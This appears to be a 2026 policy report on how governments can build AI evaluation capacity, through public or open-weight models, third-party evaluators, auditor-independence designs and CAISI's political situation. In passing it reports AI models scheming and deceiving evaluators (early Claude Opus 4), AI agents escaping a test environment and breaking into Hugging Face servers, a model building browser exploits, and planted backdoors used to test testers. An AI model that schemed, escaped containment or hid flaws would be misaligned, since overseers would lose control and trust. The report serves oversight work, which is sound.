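| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | More than 7 years |

Britain plans to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, which could shorten a training run of 10²⁶ operations to about a month if the new chips could work on it together. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by 125.

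If Anthropic's figure is right, computing power also explains less of the companies' lead than governments might assume. A public laboratory with fifteen times the computing power the Swiss used would match the limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. It would still lack Anthropic's data and training methods, and the engineers who developed those methods. A government would have to recruit these engineers at the salaries described earlier.

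### Small models that answer one question

Training the 13-billion-parameter model described in the previous section would take about 14,000 GPU hours, which would cost roughly $18,000 on Isambard-AI. A single 90-day run on the whole machine would use as many GPU hours as training about 840 such models.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is another example of what researchers can learn from such models, like the studies of planted documents and of stories about dangerous AI. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI, tested whether developers could make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous biology from its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well on other subjects. They still knew much less after the researchers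 trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering would do little to stop an attacker with a good search tool.

This result lets a government ask a company that is about to release a model's parameters whether it filtered the training data and, if not, why. Testing the company's model would have shown only that it contained too much knowledge of biology. As with the earlier experiments, only the companies can easily check whether the result holds in much larger models.

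Governments can also use experimental models to measure how good their testers are. An office could train a model with a hidden flaw, as Marks and colleagues did, and give it to staff who do not know what the flaw is. If staff find only three of ten flaws planted this way, ministers should not be reassured when the same staff find nothing wrong with a company's model. An office that tests only company models cannot calculate the share of flaws its staff find, because nobody knows how many flaws those models contain.

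### Starting from an open-weight model

Governments can learn a good deal without training a model from scratch. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the Chinese model within three weeks of its release and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up properly. They also found that it scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt Z.ai had supplied, the kind of detail testers need to know to measure a model fairly. Z.ai did not have to approve any of this and could not see the questions.

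Testers who trained such a model further would learn how to shape a finished model's behaviour, but not how to choose trillions of tokens of data or rescue a failing training run. Open models can also reveal dangers to the public directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

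How much open-weight models reveal about closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka used an index of general ability and looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score.

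| Estimate | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
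| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and skills. It is unclear whether open models lag more in hacking than in general. CAISI found a smaller gap for hacking, but Epoch AI found an average general gap of four months in the first part of 2026, which is less than Barry's later figure for hacking.

The gap also depends on the date of the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, released the parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

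The measured gap also differs by whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of questions and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. On a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus scored 61%. The public questions may have leaked into training data, or they may have become so easy that the best models score about the same.

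UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try hard to find the best set-up for them, but most of the other biases probably make the gap between open and closed models look too small. Every estimate starts from a closed model's public release, but companies have often used their models internally for months by then. A government that needs to know what companies are building now should therefore treat the estimated gap of three to seven months as a minimum.

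### Relying on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind them. A Western government that studies open models to reduce its dependence on American companies may therefore come to depend on Chinese ones.

This dependence is limited, because nobody can change or take away a model that a government has already downloaded. Access to the next model is less certain. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters while it finished safety work. That was a sensible reason, but a company could also stop releasing parameters to charge for access or because Beijing told it to.

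Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. An open-weight model could contain a backdoor like the one in the experiment described earlier, and developers seldom publish the training data that might reveal it. A government can safely study such a model on an isolated computer, but it should be more careful about using one to write software or grade other models' answers. Apertus is easier to inspect because its training data are public, but it is much weaker. A testing office could use Apertus to study how data shape behaviour, and use the strongest open-weight model, whatever its origin, to practise measuring dangerous abilities.

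### Cost, obsolescence and racing

A 90-day run on Isambard-AI would cost about $15 million at the rate calculated earlier, as much as CAISI's funding for the year. It would also take a quarter of the machine's annual capacity away from other users. Swissinfo reports that Apertus's large share of Swiss public computing has already caused debate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add to the cost. A government that mainly wants to check companies' claims could buy far more testing with the same money.

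A public model also goes out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that pace, quarterly additions would grow about a hundredfold during Isambard-AI's five-year grant. A government with a frontier model would have to keep paying for successors, or it would fall behind within months. The skills gained from training one last longer, since an engineer who has diagnosed one failing training run will be better at diagnosing the next.

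Advocates of public AI reply that depending on companies has drawbacks too. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that a state that leaves a vital technology to a few private contractors risks high prices and conflicts of interest, and that it needs its own capacity to build AI. This is a good argument for keeping some people in public service who know how to train models. It is a weaker argument for trying to match the companies' most advanced models, because a public laboratory would still need the same few chip suppliers and would have to compete with the companies for engineers.

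Critics also worry that public models would speed up competition. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals might respond to such a project with sabotage or a race of their own. Their warning hardly applies to a translation model two years behind the frontier, but public research can still help other developers move faster. Any company can copy the published Apertus training method, which in smaller trials needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same error.

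### When the state builds what it oversees

A government that trains an advanced model has reasons to want it to succeed. Ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on it may resist a safety rule that would delay it, and testers may hesitate to criticise a project their own department is paying for. A milder version of this conflict of interest already exists in Britain, where the department that houses UK AISI also promotes the AI industry.

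The US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, is a warning against combining the two roles. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some experts at the government's own laboratories doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the commission of playing down those doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

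Those experts understood the danger because they worked for the government's nuclear programme, so the conflict of interest is not a reason for governments to avoid building models altogether. A university consortium or research agency could train a public model, and testers from the oversight body could join the project for a year at a time. The oversight body would have no stake in the project's budget or success, and people outside government would test the model before release. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the national laboratories for safety research, but the department that owns the laboratories has no say over which reactors the commission licenses.

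## Academic and nonprofit evaluators

Governments can also draw on third-party evaluators for expertise they lack. Civil service pay scales don't apply to these organisations, and some already test unreleased models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It gets money from UK AISI and advises the EU AI Office under a small contract. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. How much a government can learn from evaluators depends largely on the terms they work under, most of which developers set.

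### How an outside evaluation runs

The developer usually picks the evaluator, and the two negotiate a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees. The evaluator gets access to a model for a limited time, sometimes with internal documents and staff interviews. It runs its tests and sends a draft report to the developer, which checks for errors and for information it wants to keep secret. Then the evaluator publishes a report, or the developer summarises the findings in the system card, a document it releases alongside a new model.

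In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a harsh verdict, but readers learned of it from the company whose model was tested.

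Apollo started in 2023 as a project sponsored by the nonprofit Rethink Priorities and relied mainly on philanthropic grants. It seems to publish less about its testing contracts than METR does. It has also worked with developers on research. In 2025, it and OpenAI tested a way of training models not to scheme. If Apollo later evaluated a model trained this way, it would partly be judging its own work, a conflict that financial auditors have to avoid.

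METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept many free tokens for using the companies' models. Foundations and wealthy individuals provide most of its funding.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning, and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier contracts had given companies that right. They could still remove private information about themselves, and any of them could drop out partway through without METR disclosing that they had.

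METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. Each choice was probably justifiable, but together they show how an honest evaluator can favor a company without taking its money.

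METR got more access on its next project. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had considered the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

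METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A government could cite that judgment against Anthropic, but officials who read only the public version could not check the evidence behind it. They would be relying on METR much as they had relied on Anthropic, though METR has less reason to mislead them.

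In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to station evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

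### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff being willing to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October.

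The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what they had shared or with whom, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

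Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material for a project with other companies. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

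Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because they have seen that a mistake in what they share can get them fired.

A contract could reduce that risk by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. It could also let them speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and require the company to notify the evaluator before disciplining anyone over such a conversation. METR could not enforce these terms on a company that refused them, but a government could by extending whistleblower protection to employees who speak in good faith to an approved evaluator.

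### What happens when a company picks and pays its auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

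The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. The remaining 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

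Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. At least 52 of every 93 plants that the auditors passed were therefore over the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

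The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than chimney measurements, because two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A regulator could instead check evaluators with models that contain planted flaws, like those described in the previous section. If it checked one report in five this way, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed four times what an evaluator gained by lying, by the same reasoning as for company fines.

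Bond ratings provide evidence on how an evaluator's source of payment affects its judgments. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors for ratings, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, because its ratings rose.

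Industry funding can do less harm if companies cannot choose who evaluates them. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their products. The fee for a full application was $4.3 million in 2025. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. GAO found that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from about 3.1% to 3.5%.

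But the fees gave the industry influence over deadlines. The FDA negotiates its review targets with drug companies every five years, before Congress renews the fees. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The fees therefore seem to have done more good than harm, but anyone designing a similar system for AI should keep the companies that pay the fees from setting the deadlines.

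### Five designs compared

Proposals to make outside evaluators useful to governments differ mainly in who chooses the evaluator and who pays.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contracts, as now | The developer | Donors or the developer |
| Grants and research networks | A public institute | Taxpayers, sometimes with companies and foundations |
| Safe harbour | Researchers choose what to test | The researchers' employers or funders |
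| Licensed verification bodies | Probably the developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a common fee |

A public institute can pay universities and nonprofits to work on problems it chooses. UK AISI did this with the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund it announced in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control. The institute gets to know dozens of specialists and can call on them later without hiring them. But Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the project's backers, so even a publicly led programme may rely partly on the industry. Grants also do not give researchers access to unreleased models.

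A government that wants a permanent team could fund a separate laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract but is outside the civil service. It could recruit from the same pool as industry and retain its staff's knowledge between projects. This would solve much of the pay problem described earlier, though the government would be almost its only customer.

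Researchers who test a released AI model without the developer's permission can lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and could let universities or another trusted body decide which researchers qualify.

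American law provides only part of this protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue them. In 2024, US copyright officials refused to create an exemption for research on AI's trustworthiness, concluding that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

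The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could pose as researchers. Requiring researchers to register in advance would help, and a company could still block an account that was causing real harm. The protection should not excuse negligence by professional auditors. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, has suggested that independent evaluation may require liability for auditors as well as protection for researchers. A safe harbour costs the government almost nothing and no company can control who benefits, but it helps only with models that researchers can already access.

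The draft Great American AI Act would have independent organisations audit large developers. According to *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a summary by the software company Airia, states would license these auditors, who would check twice a year whether developers met their duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The auditors could not have a direct business relationship with the companies they audited. Under the House bill described earlier, CAISI would certify such verifiers, rather than the states.

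State licensing could lead to weak standards if an auditor licensed in one state could work in all of them. A state that wanted to attract audit firms might make its licence easy to get, and developers could then hire firms licensed there. The draft would also protect verifiers from civil liability for their conclusions. This would bring more firms into the market but remove one of the few penalties for a careless audit.

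Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by an executive at an audit firm, argues that strict rules keep careful auditors from being undercut by firms that do the work badly. He was responding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads another audit firm, sees a large loophole in that pledge. Both firms would probably gain business from formal requirements, but the Gujarat results support their argument.

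Auditors also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Verifying that a model is safe is much harder than verifying that a company reported an incident within the legal deadline, and a licensed auditor's signature could make a safety finding look more certain than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

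### The clearinghouse, step by step

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose or pay their auditors. Congress would start by creating a federal clearinghouse to oversee private audit firms. The proposal calls for private auditors rather than a new testing agency because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

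Next, the clearinghouse would accredit firms that met minimum standards. It could test each applicant on several models with planted flaws, since paper qualifications would be a poor test in such a young field. It could then accredit each firm only for the kinds of risk that firm was good at finding, so a firm that excelled at finding cyberattack risks would not automatically be allowed to judge biological risks.

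Developers that joined would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to pay auditors and help new firms enter the market. If five developers each paid $6 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $30 million, about twice CAISI's funding. No auditor would lose income by displeasing one developer. However, joining would be optional, and the five might threaten to leave together if the clearinghouse became too strict.

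A company with something to hide has the most reason to avoid voluntary audits. Grossman and Milgrom's argument suggests that customers and officials would become suspicious of any company that did, but only if they paid attention and could act on their suspicion. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits for models the government buys. That would give most large American developers a good reason to take part, though a company that sold nothing to the government could still refuse.

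Finally, the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job. Suppose two of ten accredited firms are lenient. If developers can choose, the lenient firms may get most of the work, and the other eight will be tempted to copy them. If the clearinghouse assigns firms at random, a developer has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. If it randomly assigns two firms to each audit, the chance that both are lenient is 1 in 45. Under random assignment, a strict firm gets as much work as a lenient one, so it has no commercial reason to relax its standards.

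Random assignment of auditors works less well if few firms are qualified. If a specialty has only three such firms, a developer knows roughly who will audit it and may hope to hire some of their staff. The auditor will also still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, unless the law gives auditors a right of access like those discussed earlier.

Someone would also have to oversee the clearinghouse. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has played a similar role in American accounting since 2002, inspecting the firms that audit listed companies. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI clearinghouse would hold similar secrets, such as which models contained planted flaws, and its employees would be attractive recruits for the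 firms it oversaw.

### Where the dependence goes

Evaluators currently depend on AI companies for access, which gives the companies influence even when they pay the evaluators nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a real check because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Free tokens are also a large subsidy. Without them, the ten-model testing programme described earlier would cost an evaluator about $2.6 million a year.

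A government could replace that subsidy fairly cheaply by paying for the tokens itself. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so dependence on developers for access is more serious. In Europe, the code of practice makes it somewhat harder for developers to withdraw access, because its signatories have promised it to evaluators. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that this access must be free.

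Companies also take a risk when they give evaluators access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Small nonprofits will struggle to protect secrets as well as the companies do, and a serious theft would give every developer a reason to restrict access. Public money for evaluators should therefore cover security as well as research.

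Philanthropic funding creates a different dependence. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. METR mostly stopped taking Coefficient's money directly, but received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits he cannot prove it.

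None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against such influence. Donors more obviously affect which questions evaluators study. If a few wealthy people care most about losing control of AI, evaluators will develop more expertise in that than in, say, how chatbots affect people with mental illness. A government that relied on these evaluators would inherit the donors' priorities.

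Evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists as companies and governments. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic and UK AISI, and Balesni worked at Apollo. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Policy researchers make similar moves. Contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI, Coefficient Giving and the California government, according to its author notes.

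The evaluators' rules miss some of the conflicts this creates. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard's checklist covers whether an evaluator currently works for the company or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs or pending offers. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Medical journals commonly ask about the previous few years, and evaluators could easily do the same.

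The standard also requires evaluators to disclose investments by competitors but does not clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI might reasonably worry about what a competitor could learn through its investment, and the public might worry that two companies that assess each other through evaluators they fund would both prefer lenient assessments.

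Supporters of outside evaluation have good answers to some of these criticisms. An imperfect evaluator can still find things that nobody outside the company would otherwise know, and METR publishes more about its own weaknesses than most government testers do. Strict rules against past industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. It may be better to let former employees advise on tests while others write the conclusions, as in a government office.

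Several competing evaluators would be safer than one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. If each evaluator had a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, two working independently would have an 84% chance between them, and three would have a 94% chance.

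Evaluators who share training, methods and friends tend to miss the same flaws. If their common methods cannot detect a fifth of flaws, and each evaluator finds 75% of the rest, each finds 60% overall. Two together would find 75%, three would find 79%, and a fourth from the same circle would add less than one percentage point. A government should therefore look for evaluators with different backgrounds, such as hospital researchers or people who defend banks from hackers, even if they know less about AI at first.

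Public funding would help academic and nonprofit evaluators, and the sums are small. METR said in late 2025 that each of its three main research programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The $15 million total equals CAISI's annual funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would instead have companies pay into an independently managed fund, with clear rules on which assessors could qualify. Government grants protect evaluators from company pressure better than company money does, but a government that wants favourable results for its national champions can also cut off an evaluator's funding. Long grants from several governments would make that harder.

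Even if evaluators were well funded and independent, officials would still be reading redacted reports. A law could require evaluators to give the full version to a government office that can understand it, under the same secrecy rules as the office's own tests. Officials could also work alongside the evaluators for a few weeks on each project, instead of only buying finished reports, so that they see the evidence and learn some of the skills.

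## Political control over the government's own experts

Government testers who are independent of AI companies still work for politicians, who can dismiss them, stop them from publishing or decide without asking them. The earlier example assumed that whoever measures a model's danger also makes the decision. Suppose instead that testers measure correctly half the time, but officials use the result only a quarter of the time and otherwise rely on the company's advice. The expected error is then 0.027, the same as if testers measured correctly one time in eight and officials always used the results. If officials always used the existing testers' results, the error would fall to 0.015 without any new staff, computers or access.

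### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was removed four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The department instead appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

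Burns would have had to judge his former employer's models, so someone worried about regulatory capture could defend this decision. But recusal could have dealt with much of that conflict of interest, and CAISI kept other staff who had worked for developers, including Paul Christiano.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, describes a pause while the administration carried out its new executive order on AI security. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

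The order shifted control over some findings to an intelligence agency. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Budd (2026) noted that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. He accepted the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, because its findings helped other researchers and made businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models.

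CAISI still publishes some assessments. In July it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and its assessment of GLM-5.2 is also public. Both models are Chinese. If testers found serious flaws in three of ten American models and three of ten Chinese models but published only the Chinese results, businesses would learn only about the flaws in the Chinese models.

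Even the results on Chinese models had gaps. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in these models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate.

CAISI also had little influence over the year's biggest decisions about American models. It seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

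Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Anthropic later said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing assessments of such models, so the public learned the researchers' opinion from Anthropic.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. CyberScoop reports that the Commerce Department did not explain the circumstances. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. In August, Khanna asked the department to justify the leadership changes and the limits on publication. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

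That autumn, the centre got its third name in three years. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that the president ordered a change in the government's term for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI. The new name gave the centre no power over companies.

In October the White House planned to place three of the centre's senior officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to AI decisions (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier.

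In November, ABC News published an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, because nobody has written down who may edit a report or order a test.

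Some of the centre's work now reaches the public through companies. In late October, Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks that it had produced with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. The test may be excellent, but a government that publishes through such a company is relying on the industry again.

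### Why politicians should direct experts

Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they are not trained to judge how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicine or a stronger economy. An unelected office that decided this alone would be making policy, and voters could not remove its staff as they can a president. Specialists may also exaggerate the importance of the danger they study. A president is therefore entitled to choose CAISI's director, set its priorities and reject its advice.

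Moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House could solve the problem that appeared in June, when CAISI had test results but little influence. UK AISI already benefits from a similar connection, because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Such closeness becomes dangerous when people who want a particular decision can also change the evidence for it. CAISI could reduce that danger by recording its findings before its leaders meet White House staff, and by keeping the original version if anyone asks for changes.

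Some findings should also stay secret. A prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot is dangerous to publish, and a report that a model is unusually easy to misuse could attract criminals before the company fixes it. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Companies might also share less with CAISI if they knew it would publish everything.

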